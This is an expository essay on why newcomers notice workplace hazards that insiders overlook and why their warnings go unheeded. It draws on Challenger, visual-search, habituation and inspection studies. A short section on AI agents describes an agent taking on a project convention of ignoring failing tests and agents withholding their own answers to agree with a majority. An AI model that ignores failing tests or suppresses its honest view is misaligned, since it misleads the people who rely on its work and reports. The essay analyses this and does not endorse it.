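# Newcomers' fresh eyes as a safety asset, and why their concerns go unheard

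## Fresh eyes, silence and the steps between noticing a hazard and fixing it

In writing on workplace safety, *fresh eyes* means the ability to notice what others overlook because they have grown used to it. After some weeks, a blocked fire door or an alarm that nobody answers stops standing out. A *newcomer*, someone in the first months of a job, a team or a site, may still notice such hazards, while an *insider*, someone who has worked there long enough to share the place's habits, overlooks them. The idea appeals to managers partly because every workplace takes on new people anyway, and asking them what looks odd costs almost nothing.

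In *Organizational Entry*, the organizational researcher Meryl Reis Louis (1979) gave an early account of why newcomers and insiders see differently. She argued that insiders normally know what to expect, so little surprises them or needs explaining. Newcomers arrive with expectations, many of them unconscious. When something doesn't fit, they are surprised, look for an explanation, choose a response, and then revise what they expect next time. This limits the use of fresh eyes as a safety measure, because each surprise a newcomer explains away makes the next one less likely. Drawing on earlier work, Louis put the period of "learning the ropes" at six to ten months. Her paper is theoretical and concerns why graduates quit their first jobs, so the figure is at best a rough guide to how long a newcomer goes on noticing hazards.

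### How a departure becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term *normalization of deviance* to describe how a group comes to treat a departure from its own standard as normal. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had to keep hot gas from escaping between the segments of the booster rockets, and NASA knew they were unreliable. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers could examine the seals only after a flight, when they would work out what had gone wrong and fix it. The shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. On the morning of the last launch, the temperature was 36°F. Engineers at the booster's manufacturer had advised against launching below 53°F, but their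 managers overruled them.

Vaughan told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that the managers' conduct had complied fully with NASA's rules, although she had expected to find violations. An auditor comparing that conduct with the rulebook might have had little to report.

*Socialization* is the process by which a newcomer learns a group's norms, knowledge and habits. Edgar Schein's *Organizational Socialization and the Profession of Management* described it as indoctrination and training in what an organization holds important. Every workplace needs it, but newcomers learn bad habits along with good ones. *When Cutting Corners Becomes the Norm* (Acord, 2025), an article for the US Army's safety centre, quotes a warning that the safety consultant Robert Figlock gave senior officers in 2005. He said that once a shortcut is routine, a newcomer who learns on the job may take it for the rule.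 A newcomer who did so would never see the shortcut's hazard with fresh eyes.

In *Normalization of deviance*, the programmer Dan Luu passes on a slower version from his fellow programmer Julia Evans. A new person joins a software team and is appalled. The experienced members reply that they know and are concerned too. The new person gets used to things and gives the same reply when the next recruit arrives, equally appalled. This is an anecdote, but it complicates the case for fresh eyes. The experienced members already see the problem and have stopped doing anything about it, so a newcomer who points it out tells them nothing new.

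### Who counts as new

Discussions of fresh eyes often run together three groups of people whose positions differ a good deal.

New employees intend to stay and depend on the goodwill of the colleagues whose habits they would be criticizing. They also lose their fresh eyes as they settle in.

People who rotate through crews, shifts or sites, such as a relief pilot or a nurse on loan from another ward, know the trade and its standards but not the habits of the crew they are joining. They often move on before they adapt to those habits, and may also leave before they learn whether anyone fixed what they reported.

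*External reviewers* are inspectors, auditors or peers who examine a workplace without belonging to it. Finding fault is their job, and they usually have a formal channel for reporting it, so they face much less social risk than a new employee does. But they may see the workplace for only a few hours or days. A result about one of these groups does not easily apply to another. For example, if a new inspector finds more violations than the old one did, that does not show that a trainee would dare to mention them.

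Across all three, a newcomer may also be a *novice*, new to the work itself, or may have done similar work elsewhere. This matters because, under Louis's notion of contrast, what stands out to a person in a new setting depends on the settings that person has known before, so two people who make the same move will notice different things. One recruit Louis quotes had no idea how much windows mattered to her until she had spent a week in a staff room without any. A novice has no earlier workplace to compare with this one. She can notice that a practice contradicts her training or alarms her, but she cannot easily tell whether it would alarm anyone in the trade, and Figlock's warning applies to her most of all.

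Experienced newcomers know what is normal in other workplaces. Luu describes engineers who move from companies with solid operating practices to fast-growing ones that never acquired them. They are shocked, often try to fix things, and leave when they can't change much. *Reclaiming the Social in Socialization*, a study of how newcomers take up an organization's practices, found that people with substantial work experience drew on it to understand their new workplace. It also found that newcomers who received more explanation from insiders tended to reproduce existing practice, while those who received less relied on what they already knew. If that holds generally, thorough induction has an overlooked drawback, because it makes newcomers less likely to use what they learned elsewhere.

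Experience elsewhere helps newcomers spot a problem only if the other workplace was better, though. Luu once worked on an open-source project whose build (the automated process that turns its code into a working program) kept breaking, and he was told that this was normal, even better than average. He checked the data and found that the project was close to the worst in its class. When he wrote that modest effort could keep a build passing nearly all the time, the most common reply was that his colleagues must be superstars, because everybody breaks the build a few times a week. A programmer who moved between those commenters' workplaces would have noticed no difference.

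### Four steps that must all succeed

A newcomer's fresh eyes make a workplace safer only if four things happen in order. The newcomer must notice the hazard, judge that it is wrong, and say so, and then somebody must act on the warning.

A newcomer may notice something odd and wrongly accept an insider's assurance that it is fine, or she may condemn a practice that is sound. Vaughan made the second error herself. She came to the Challenger records knowing nothing about aerospace engineering, and about halfway through a year of study she concluded that she had made "a tremendous mistake". Davies reports her saying that much of what looked deviant to outsiders was normal practice in the field, because no test could reproduce all the forces that act on a shuttle and engineers had to learn by flying it. The presidential commission made a similar error. Vaughan told Columbia Magazine that one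 member did not understand the language a NASA manager was using and so misread how the agency made decisions. Vaughan and the commission had full access to the documents. A trainee in her second week has far less to go on, and each false alarm may make her colleagues less likely to believe her next warning.

The steps multiply. Take some invented numbers: a newcomer has a 0.5 chance of noticing a given hazard; having noticed it, a 0.8 chance of judging it wrong; having judged it wrong, a 0.5 chance of saying so; and once she has said so, there is a 0.3 chance that someone acts. The chance that her presence leads to a repair is

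0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06,

or six hazards in every hundred. (Each number is conditional on the step before it, so the multiplication does not require the steps to be independent of one another.)

If the newcomer noticed every hazard, the product would rise to 0.12, and 88 of every 100 hazards would still remain. If her noticing stayed at 0.5 but somebody acted on every warning she gave, the product would be 0.20. Raising both speaking up and heeding to 0.8, with noticing still at 0.5, would give 0.256. Doubling any one step doubles the product, but noticing starts at 0.5 and can double only once, so a weaker step has more room to improve.

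The same arithmetic can favour the insider. Suppose that an insider notices only 0.2 of hazards and judges them as well as the newcomer does, but speaks up 0.6 of the time and gets action on 0.7 of those occasions. The product is about 0.067, slightly better than the newcomer's, even though the insider notices less than half as many hazards. Louis's account gives a reason to expect a gap like this. People can seldom take their influence and access to information with them to a new workplace, so newcomers usually start at the edge of the informal networks through which things get done.

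Extra newcomers help less when they all report to the same people. If ten newcomers each had an independent 0.06 chance of getting the hazard fixed, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.94¹⁰, about 46 per cent. Now suppose the 0.3 for heeding means that three managers in ten act on every warning and the other seven never act on any. A single newcomer's chance is still 0.06, but the chance that at least one of ten succeeds under the same manager is about 27 per cent, and no number of further recruits can lift it above 30. Evans's story of one appalled recruit after another describes a team with an unresponsive manager.

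Luu gives a small example in which he noticed a problem, judged it correctly and spoke up, but his group did not fix it. Within about a year of leaving school, he saw the group doing something plainly inferior and raised it with the senior person there. The senior person conceded that Luu's way made failure less likely and no worse if it happened, but a failure under the new method would embarrass the group, so nothing changed.

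### Voice, silence and listening

Researchers call speaking up at work *voice*. *Promotive* voice offers an improvement, and *prohibitive* voice warns of a harm. Noort, Reader and Gillespie's *Speaking up to prevent harm* (2019) uses *safety voice* for speaking up to prevent accidents and physical harm. Psych Safety's summary of that review, also titled *Speaking Up to Prevent Harm*, places safety voice nearer to the prohibitive kind because it responds to a perceived hazard. When a survey reports that newcomers "speak up", it matters which kind of voice they used, because a suggestion for a better rota and a warning about a disabled alarm both count, but the warning usually carries an accusation.

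*Silence* means withholding a concern. A manager who hears nothing cannot tell whether people are withholding concerns or have none. Luu relays a case from John Banja's paper on healthcare, in which people guessed at a doctor's poor handwriting because he turned nasty when they asked what he had written. In Luu's experience, people also hold back in workplaces that prize niceness, because they fear looking mean.

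*Psychological safety* is the belief that one can ask questions, admit mistakes or object in a group without being punished or humiliated. Newcomers tend to start with more of it than insiders have.

How the person warned responds is *safety listening*. In their review of the subject, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Safety listening in organizations*, found 36 different terms or definitions for it, a sign of how little the fields that study it had talked to each other. In a second paper Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) sorted the responses into six behaviours, in three pairs:

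- action: implementing what the speaker asks for, or declining to;
- sensemaking: questioning the speaker, or elaborating on the concern;
- non-engagement: dismissing the concern, or token listening, which gives the appearance of attention and no more.

Declining a suggestion counts as action in this scheme, which seems right, because a newcomer who has misjudged a sound practice ought to hear "no", preferably with a reason. A workplace can therefore listen well and still not adopt most of its newcomers' suggestions, so the share of warnings that lead to a change is only a crude measure of listening. In the thesis *Safety listening*, Pandolfo argues for studying the listener because researchers have mostly tried to get people to speak, and speaking may be futile if nobody takes up a legitimate complaint.

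### AI agents as permanent newcomers

An *AI agent* is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model works from its *context window*, the text it can take into account at one time, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the files it has opened. A *fresh session* is a run that starts without the conversation, notes or memory of earlier work.

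An AI agent that starts each task with no memory of the last resembles a newcomer who never settles in. It loses what it learned about the project's oddities, along with any habit of overlooking them. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises users to think of its model Claude as a brilliant new employee who lacks context on their norms and workflows. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* quotes another Anthropic comparison, to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. Both passages treat the missing memory as a handicap, but it might be an asset for safety, because the agent doesn't remember earlier false alarms that could lead it to dismiss a new warning.

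In practice, few agents start so blank. Anthropic explains in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that each session starts with a fresh context window, then loads a file of standing instructions people have written for the project and notes the agent has kept from earlier corrections and preferences. The company suggests adding whatever a new teammate would need to know to the file, including conventions and "always do X" rules. A command can also draft the file from conventions the agent finds in the existing code. These written instructions and notes socialize the agent in seconds, whereas Louis's graduates needed months. If the team's convention is to ignore a failing test, a line in the file can pass that on to every later session, and the agent is then in the same position as Figlock's recruit, who mistakes the shortcut for the rule.

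An agent is more like a newcomer with experience elsewhere than a novice, because its training text covers the practices of many workplaces. That text may also have given it bad habits that are common across a whole industry, along with the good ones.

The four steps apply to both agents and people. Silence is even easier to count in agents, at least when an experimenter knows what answer an agent gives on its own. The *withholding rate* is the share of chances to disagree in which the agent states the majority's answer instead of its own.

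## Models and laboratory tests of how familiarity changes what people notice

In a laboratory, experimenters know what is in front of a person and can count what she misses, so they can study noticing and judging without depending on what people choose to report. Familiarity might make an insider worse at telling hazards from harmless things, or it might leave that ability intact but make her want more evidence before she calls anything a hazard.

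### Sensitivity and criterion

*Signal detection theory*, a standard way of scoring yes-or-no judgements, measures these separately. It starts from two proportions. The hit rate is the share of real hazards that a person flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless things that she flags. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then

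sensitivity: d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

criterion: c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

A person who flags hazards and harmless things equally often has a d′ of zero, because she can't tell them apart. A positive c means she leans towards saying nothing is wrong, and a c of zero means she leans neither way.

Suppose an insider has a d′ of 2. When she started, her criterion was zero, and she flagged 84 per cent of hazards and 16 per cent of harmless things. Years later her criterion has drifted to 1, and she flags 50 per cent of hazards and 2.3 per cent of harmless things. Her d′ is still 2, so she has not lost any ability to tell the two apart. A novice with a d′ of only 1 and a criterion of zero is much worse at telling them apart, yet she flags 69 per cent of hazards, more than the insider now does, along with 31 per cent of harmless things.

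The novice also raises far more false alarms. If each of them checks 1,000 things, including 10 hazards, the novice flags about 7 hazards and 305 harmless things, while the insider flags 5 hazards and about 23 harmless things. Roughly one in 45 of the novice's warnings is right, compared with nearly one in five of the insider's. A manager who has to look into every warning will soon prefer the insider's. But if colleagues teach the novice to be as sparing with warnings as they are, her criterion moves to 1 and her hit rate drops to 31 per cent, well below the insider's 50 per cent.

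### When hazards are rare

Criteria can drift within a single laboratory session. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, tested how well people find things that rarely appear. Observers searched pictures somewhat like the ones airport baggage screeners see. They missed 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did.

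In some of those misses, people may have seen the target but answered too quickly. In 2007 Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, had 20 young adults look for tools among toys, fruit, clothing and birds in 1,400 displays. Half of the participants could not change their answers. They missed 10 per cent of tools when half the displays contained one, 19 per cent when a tenth did and 31 per cent when a fiftieth did. The other half could press a key to reverse their last answer, and their miss rates were 4, 10 and 10 per cent, so people had often seen the tool and answered "no" too quickly. Haste can't be the whole explanation, because in later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, even when they could correct themselves. Fleck and Mitroff pointed out that radiologists spend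 30 to 90 seconds on an image, so haste of this kind is unlikely to explain what they miss.

The best summary of this work is *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), which pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity shifted people's criteria strongly towards "nothing there", with a standardized difference of 1.80 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). The difference in sensitivity was 0.13, which is consistent with no effect. The size of the shift in criteria is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported more extreme results, which can be a sign that weak findings went unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects had usable data.

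So rarity changes how much evidence people want, but not how skilled they are. Professional training gives little protection, since Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and security officers. Being new gives no lasting protection either, because at a site where hazards are rare, a newcomer's criterion should start to drift once she has looked at enough things that turned out to be fine.

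An insider's criterion can also move back. The trade article *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which expert readers missed 30 per cent of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but only 12 per cent of the same cancers in a set where it was common. Changing the mix of cases therefore helped experienced staff notice more, which is what a manager might hope to gain from a new recruit. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews an attempt by Wolfe's group to use this effect. They tried several remedies, and only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare ones. These bursts also increased false alarms.

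The drift was larger in experiments where people were told after every trial whether they had been right, probably because, when targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the drift reverses, and people stretch the category to take in milder cases as clear ones become rare. Workers seldom learn that they have overlooked a hazard. They mostly see another day without an accident, which looks the same whether there was no hazard or there was one that did no harm. NASA had that kind of feedback about its O-rings each time a shuttle came back. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schwark's group falsely told people that some of their correct "no" answers had been misses, and people became readier to say "yes". Misleading reassurance would probably make them less ready.

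Drift can also be specific to one type of hazard. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. The same players spotted 92 per cent of the targets that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. An insider who has come to see one hazard as normal may similarly miss it while noticing others, and her good record on the others would hide the problem.

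A rival explanation is that people miss rare targets because their minds wander when targets are rare, as *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, published in June 2026, argues. If so, a newcomer might do better while the work is new enough to hold her attention, and a bored insider would need a break or a more varied job more than a lower criterion.

### When hazards are always there

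A blocked fire door poses the opposite problem, because staff see it every day. *Habituation* is a decreased response to a repeated stimulus. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tracked habituation to computer security warnings, first in a brain scanner and then on people's own phones.

In the scanner, 15 people looked at 260 images a day for five days. The images included 20 warnings that always looked the same and 20 that changed colour, gained a symbol or moved. Each warning appeared four times a day. The average number of points where people's eyes settled fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight, and it fell more slowly for the warnings that changed. In an earlier scanner study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found a sharp drop in the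 brain's visual processing as early as the second time people saw a warning.

For the phone experiment, Vance and colleagues built an app store and asked students to download and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks. Each app came with a warning that listed the permissions it requested. The students first had to pass a quiz on four permissions that should make them refuse an app, such as the right to delete their photos. The analysis covered 102 students, who each saw about five warnings a day. At the start they refused 87 per cent of the risky apps. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55 per cent, and those whose warnings kept changing in appearance refused 76 per cent.

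The students still knew which permissions were dangerous. Afterwards, they rated their concern about the risky ones at an average of 6 on a 7-point scale. No app had ever harmed them, so they could reasonably have concluded that the warnings meant little, which may explain part of the fall. But both groups had the same harmless experience, so the 21-point gap between them must come from how the warnings looked.

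This gives a rough idea of how long fresh eyes last. By Louis's account, newcomers take six to ten months to learn how things are done, but the students lost much of their caution in three weeks, after about 70 warnings. A break of a day or more raised the odds of refusing a risky app by about as much as 29 earlier warnings had lowered them, though this estimate is imprecise. This suggests that a person who rotates between sites may regain some fresh perspective on each return. The study also suggests that changing an alarm may have some of the same benefit as replacing a person who no longer notices it.

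Kim, Yan and colleagues, in *Road Construction Workers’ Boredom Susceptibility, Habituation to Warning Alarms, and Accident Proneness*, put fatal accidents in road work zones at more than 100 a year and name habituation to vehicle alarms as a major reason why construction vehicles strike workers on foot. Because experimenting beside real vehicles would be unsafe, Kim, Anderson and Ahn, in *Reducing Risk Habituation to Struck-By Hazards in a Road Construction Environment* (2021), simulated a road site in virtual reality. They wanted to see whether an event in the simulation could slow the decline in workers' watchfulness. Ahn (2021), in *Preventing Struck-by Hazards*, a report on the same line of work, calls the method virtual accident simulation, in which a worker who has stopped looking round experiences the consequence without injury. Like the bursts of frequent targets, this method is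 meant to restore an insider's attention instead of bringing in someone new.

Kim has also studied what happens in the brain. He told ASME's magazine, in *Immersive Tech on the Alert*, that workers still hear the alarms but give them less attention over time. An interview-based article from Texas A&M University (2026) adds that workers may tune out the beeping to concentrate on their task. Habituation is therefore partly useful. A new worker who turns round at every beep is safer from the lorry behind her, but she gets less done and has less attention for silent hazards.

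### Two reviewers

A workplace usually adds a newcomer to a staff of insiders rather than choosing between the two, so her value depends on whether she catches things that the insiders miss.

Suppose a site has 100 hazards, of which 80 are ordinary and 20 are normalized. (All the numbers are invented.) An insider catches 80 per cent of the ordinary ones and 10 per cent of the normalized ones, so 66 in all. A newcomer knows less but has grown used to nothing, and she catches 40 per cent of both, so 40 in all. A pair overlooks a hazard only when both people do. If their misses are independent, the chance of that is the product of their miss rates. For two insiders it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for an ordinary hazard and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for a normalized one. The same sum for other pairs gives these expected finds:

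| Pair | Ordinary (of 80) | Normalized (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two insiders, independent misses | 76.8 | 3.8 | 80.6 |
| Insider and newcomer, independent misses | 70.4 | 9.2 | 79.6 |
| Two newcomers, independent misses | 51.2 | 12.8 | 64.0 |
| Two insiders who miss exactly the same hazards | 64.0 | 2.0 | 66.0 |

If two people miss hazards independently of each other, replacing one of two insiders with a newcomer barely changes the total number of hazards found. The pair finds about six fewer ordinary hazards and about five more normalized ones. The change is probably worthwhile, because an insider who overlooks an ordinary hazard today has an 80 per cent chance of catching it next time, whereas a normalized hazard can go unnoticed for years. Pairing two newcomers is a bad idea, since together they find fewer hazards than one insider alone.

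But people who trained together and share habits are unlikely to miss things independently. Suppose the second insider repeats the first one's verdict on some share of the hazards and judges the rest independently. As that share grows, the total for two insiders falls from 80.6 towards 66, dropping below the mixed pair's 79.6 once the share passes about 7 per cent. If the insiders share only their misses of normalized hazards, their total is 78.8, still below the mixed pair's. A small overlap therefore makes the newcomer the better second reviewer, provided that her misses are independent of the insider's. That condition may also fail when one language model checks another's work.

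How independent misses are seems to depend on the task. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, note that people looking for a letter T among Ls miss 5 to 10 per cent of the Ts, and that these misses are largely random, so missing a T once hardly changes the chance of missing it again. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* found that, with some displays, people missed the same target twice in 12.8 per cent of cases, compared with the 6.8 per cent expected if misses were independent. Both results concern one person looking twice. Still, if the target itself makes people miss it, a newcomer will often miss it too, and she will add less than the table indicates.

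Working alongside an insider could also undo a newcomer's independence. Having two people search together was one of the remedies for missed rare targets that Wolfe's group tried without success. The table depends on each person looking alone and somebody then combining the two lists. A newcomer who walks round with an insider and watches what the insider stops at may come back with much the same list.

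### March's model of organizational learning

The two-reviewer example is a snapshot. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, followed an organization over time, as people join, learn its ways, change them a little and leave. His model is a computer simulation with these parts:

- *Reality* is a list of 30 facts, each set at random to 1 or −1.
- The *organizational code* is what the organization officially believes about each fact: 1, −1, or 0 for no view. It starts at 0 throughout.
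- Fifty *individuals* each start with a random 1, 0 or −1 for every fact. A typical one is right about ten, wrong about ten and has no view on ten, so on balance she knows nothing.
- In each period, wherever the code has a view that differs from hers, she adopts it with probability p₁. This is the speed of socialization.
- In the same period the code moves towards the majority view of those individuals who are right about more facts than it is. How readily it moves depends on a second rate, p₂, and on the size of the majority.

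The last rule depends on k, the number of these better-informed people who disagree with the code on a given fact minus the number who agree. If k is positive, the code stays the same with probability (1 − p₂)ᵏ. For example, if p₂ is 0.5 and four people disagree with the code while one agrees, k is 3 and the code has a 0.125 chance of staying the same. People in the model learn only through the code, not by observing reality or directly from colleagues.

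Left alone, such an organization always ends in complete agreement, whether or not the shared beliefs are correct. March ran each setting 80 times and found that fast socialization brought agreement sooner but with less knowledge. The organization came to know most when individuals learned slowly from the code and the code learned quickly from them, because the code can learn only from people who differ from it. Someone who adopts the official view at once is usually better off, since the code is right more often than she is, but anything she knew that the code didn't is lost. A mix of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. The fast learners got most of the benefit from this improvement, although it came mostly from the slow learners.

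March then added turnover to the model. In each period, everyone had a probability p₃ of leaving and being replaced by a new random individual. Turnover always lowered the average person's knowledge, but its effect on the code depended on how fast people learned from it. A moderate amount of turnover improved the code when people learned fast, while any turnover made it worse when they learned slowly, since they left before they had learned much.

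An organization can learn from people who know less than those they replace. Suppose the code is right about 24 facts and wrong about 6, and p₁ is 0.9. A recruit arrives right about ten. The code learns nothing from her at first, because it learns only from people who are right about more facts than it is. After one period she has adopted nine-tenths of the official views that differed from hers. For about one recruit in 25, the few opinions she has kept happen to include more that correct the code than wrongly contradict it. She is then right about slightly more facts than the code, and it can learn from her. It can learn nothing from a veteran who agrees with it about everything, however much she knows.

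In this example the recruit is no use to the code on her first day and little use once she has fully settled in. She is most useful in between, when she has learned most of the job but still holds some of her earlier beliefs. This conflicts somewhat with the common advice to ask new people for their impressions in the first week, although a recruit with a good grounding from elsewhere might be useful much sooner than March's recruits, whose starting beliefs are random.

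The case for turnover becomes stronger when the world changes. March gave each fact a 2 per cent chance of flipping in every period. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then sank to the level of chance, because everyone had come to agree and nobody disputed what had become false. With 10 per cent turnover per period, accuracy held at a moderate level. He added that recruits chosen for their closeness to the existing code would bring much less of this benefit. A later extension of the model, *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, also found that a low level of turnover helps and offsets some of the harm from fast socialization.

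The model leaves out what makes newcomers easy to ignore. The code adopts the views of people who know more than it does, without any explanation of how they are identified and without anyone having to speak. A real manager has no such measure of knowledge and may judge a recruit by her rank, her confidence or her last false alarm. The code also weighs people by their overall knowledge, so a recruit who is right about one serious hazard but wrong about much else has no influence. March showed that differing views can be worth having even when they are mostly wrong, but his second learning rule assumes that the organization will pick out the right ones.

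### Where experience wins

When researchers ask people to find hazards in a realistic scene, experience often helps. *An Investigation on the Influence of Operation Experience on Virtual Hazard Perception* tracked the eyes of electrical workers as they searched a virtual workplace. Safety experts found more hazards than other workers did and found them faster, and the gap was clearest for the difficult hazards. Inexperienced workers looked back and forth more often and were less sure of what they saw. Experienced workers decided sooner, but they were not significantly more accurate at recognizing hazards than inexperienced workers. The experts stood out because of their knowledge of safety in particular.

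Findings from construction studies are similarly mixed. A review, *Application of Eye Tracking Technology in Aviation, Maritime, and Construction Industries*, cites work by Dzeng's group in which experienced workers spent more time searching for inconspicuous hazards than for obvious ones. That is a sensible use of attention, but novices can't do it until they know where to look. *Can a chatbot enhance hazard awareness in the construction industry?* reports that novices became more sensitive to hazards as the test scenes grew more complex, while experienced practitioners spent less time on each spot and responded with more confidence, which could come from skill or habit.

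These findings seem to conflict with the work on habituation. If repeated exposure makes people overlook danger, veterans should do worse than novices, but they mostly do as well or better. New workers' higher injury rates are also evidence against the idea that they see danger more clearly.

Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the experiments hold fixed. Vance and colleagues taught every student which permissions were dangerous before the first warning appeared, so knowledge was equal and only exposure varied. The hazard-recognition tests vary knowledge and keep exposure nearly equal, because a virtual site is new to everyone who enters it. The veteran brings her knowledge of the trade but has had no time to get used to a particular blocked exit or missing guard. In the terms used for newcomers, she is an experienced newcomer. Her good score is evidence that experience helps,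 but it is little evidence of how well she would do on the site where she has worked for ten years.

None of these experiments compared experienced workers on their own site with equally experienced workers who had never seen it, which would be the most useful test. Together, though, the results give a reason to expect that the workers new to the site would do better, because they would have the knowledge without the habituation.

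The number of hazards two reviewers find together also depends a good deal on the newcomer's experience. A novice may struggle to recognize a normalized hazard because she doesn't know the rule it breaks. If she catches 40 per cent of the ordinary hazards but only 10 per cent of the normalized ones, she and an insider find about 74, fewer than two independent insiders would. If an experienced newcomer catches 70 per cent of both kinds, she and the insider find about 90, including nearly 15 of the 20 normalized hazards that staff had stopped seeing.

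## Inspection records: what happens when the inspector changes

When an agency sends a new inspector to a restaurant or factory that the same person has inspected several times in a row, it creates something close to a test of how familiarity affects inspections. Both inspectors use the same rulebook and form, so if the new one keeps recording more violations there than the old one did, familiarity may be the reason.

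Researchers compare each site only with itself, so that a dirty restaurant never stands against a clean one. Even so, the comparison can mislead in several ways:

- *Strictness*: the new inspector may be a stricter person than her predecessor, or may care about different things.
- *Friendliness*: the returning inspector may see a violation and leave it out, from goodwill or for a bribe. Economists call the serious form of this *regulatory capture*.
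- *Assignment*: the agency may send new inspectors to sites that already worry it.
- *Improvement*: the site may fix what the inspector found last time, so that on her return there is less to find.

Inspection records are also limited to what somebody wrote down, so no statistical adjustment can distinguish between three of the four steps: noticing a hazard, judging it wrong and saying so.

### How much more a new inspector records

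Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, analysed 426,831 unannounced inspections of 60,976 Florida restaurants by the state's 358 inspectors between 2004 and 2010. The inspector was new to the restaurant in 27 per cent of these visits. Typically, an inspector visited a restaurant three or four times, about six months apart, before another inspector took over.

New inspectors recorded an average of 9.36 violations, 27 per cent more than returning ones. Much of that gap remained after Jin and Lee accounted for differences between restaurants, inspectors and periods. Compared with an inspector on her second visit, a new one recorded 17.5 per cent more critical violations, 14.6 per cent more of a middle category called risk factors, and 12.7 per cent more non-critical violations.

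Nearly all of the decline in the critical violations an inspector recorded came between her first and second visits to a restaurant. The number fell by 0.29 per inspection, about 18 per cent of the average, and then by only 0.013 between the second and third visits. Habituation ought to be more gradual. The students in Vance's phone experiment grew careless over about 70 warnings, whereas these inspectors had seen the restaurant only once before, half a year earlier.

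Jin and Lee offer a different explanation, which they call diminishing attention. On her first visit, an inspector doesn't know where the problems are, so she checks everywhere. On her second, she goes back to the places where she found problems, and the restaurant, expecting this, cleans those places up. Jin and Lee leave open whether the inspector is sensibly saving effort or is reluctant to contradict her earlier verdict.

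If they are right, the new inspector's advantage is mostly that she has a reason to search everywhere, and an agency could give a returning inspector the same reason. Florida did something like this when it issued handheld devices that reminded inspectors of about 1,000 possible violations. Lee and Jin, in *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, found that the devices led to 11 per cent more detected violations, nearly as large an effect as that of a new inspector.

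The effect is smaller in factories. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied private auditors who check whether suppliers follow the labour and safety codes of the companies that buy from them. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan a few weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers. Some were trapped behind locked exits and barred windows, which the standard forbade.

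Short and her co-authors obtained records of 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. Audit teams recorded 4 per cent fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of 6.5, when at least one member had audited the factory before.

The smaller effect may come partly from how the study measured familiarity. Nearly two-thirds of the audits had two or more auditors, so a team that counted as familiar could still include someone who had never seen the site. The study also covered only violations that auditors interpret in the same way everywhere, such as blocked exits and missing first-aid supplies. These leave less room for tiredness or leniency than judgements about cleanliness do.

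In the factory records, improvement between visits was large enough that it could distort such a comparison. Factories had about 0.9 fewer violations at their second audit than at their first, 1.3 fewer again at the third and 0.6 fewer again at the fourth. The total drop of 2.8 violations is roughly nine times the effect of a familiar auditor. Since a returning auditor always comes after an earlier audit, anyone who ignored the order of audits would wrongly attribute much of this improvement to returning auditors missing violations. Short and colleagues adjusted for the order. The problem is less serious in Florida, because the count rose again when the inspector changed. If a restaurant had simply become cleaner, it would have looked cleaner to the new inspector too.

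### Strictness, assignment and friendliness

Florida's restaurant inspectors differed widely in how many violations they recorded. Jin and Lee estimated each inspector's count relative to the others, after adjusting for the restaurants each one visited. Most estimates fell between 6 violations below the benchmark and 16 above it. The average inspection found only 7.9 violations.

Such differences could produce a gap even if no inspector's attention slips. Suppose a restaurant's regular inspector cares about bathrooms and is lenient about food temperature, so the restaurant keeps its bathrooms spotless and neglects its fridges. A new inspector who checks fridges will then find many problems. These are real hazards, but she finds them because her priorities differ from her predecessor's. A new inspector with the same priorities as the predecessor would have missed them.

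To separate the effect of newness from that of strictness, Jin and Lee gave each inspector a strictness score for each category of violation, based on her record at every restaurant she visited. Their model also included the difference between the new inspector's score and her predecessor's. This difference had little effect. A new inspector 65 per cent stricter than the last one found only 1.9 per cent more critical violations than her own strictness would predict. The increases of 13 to 18 per cent are the remaining effect of newness, and they make up about half to two-thirds of the raw gap.

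Inspectors' tastes might still differ within a category, so Jin and Lee repeated the analysis for four frequently cited items. New inspectors recorded more of all four, by 16.7, 10.8, 9.0 and 3.8 per cent. Jin and Lee concluded that differences in taste within a category explain only a small part of the effect. This seems to understate the role of taste slightly, since three of the four increases are smaller than the increase for the item's category as a whole.

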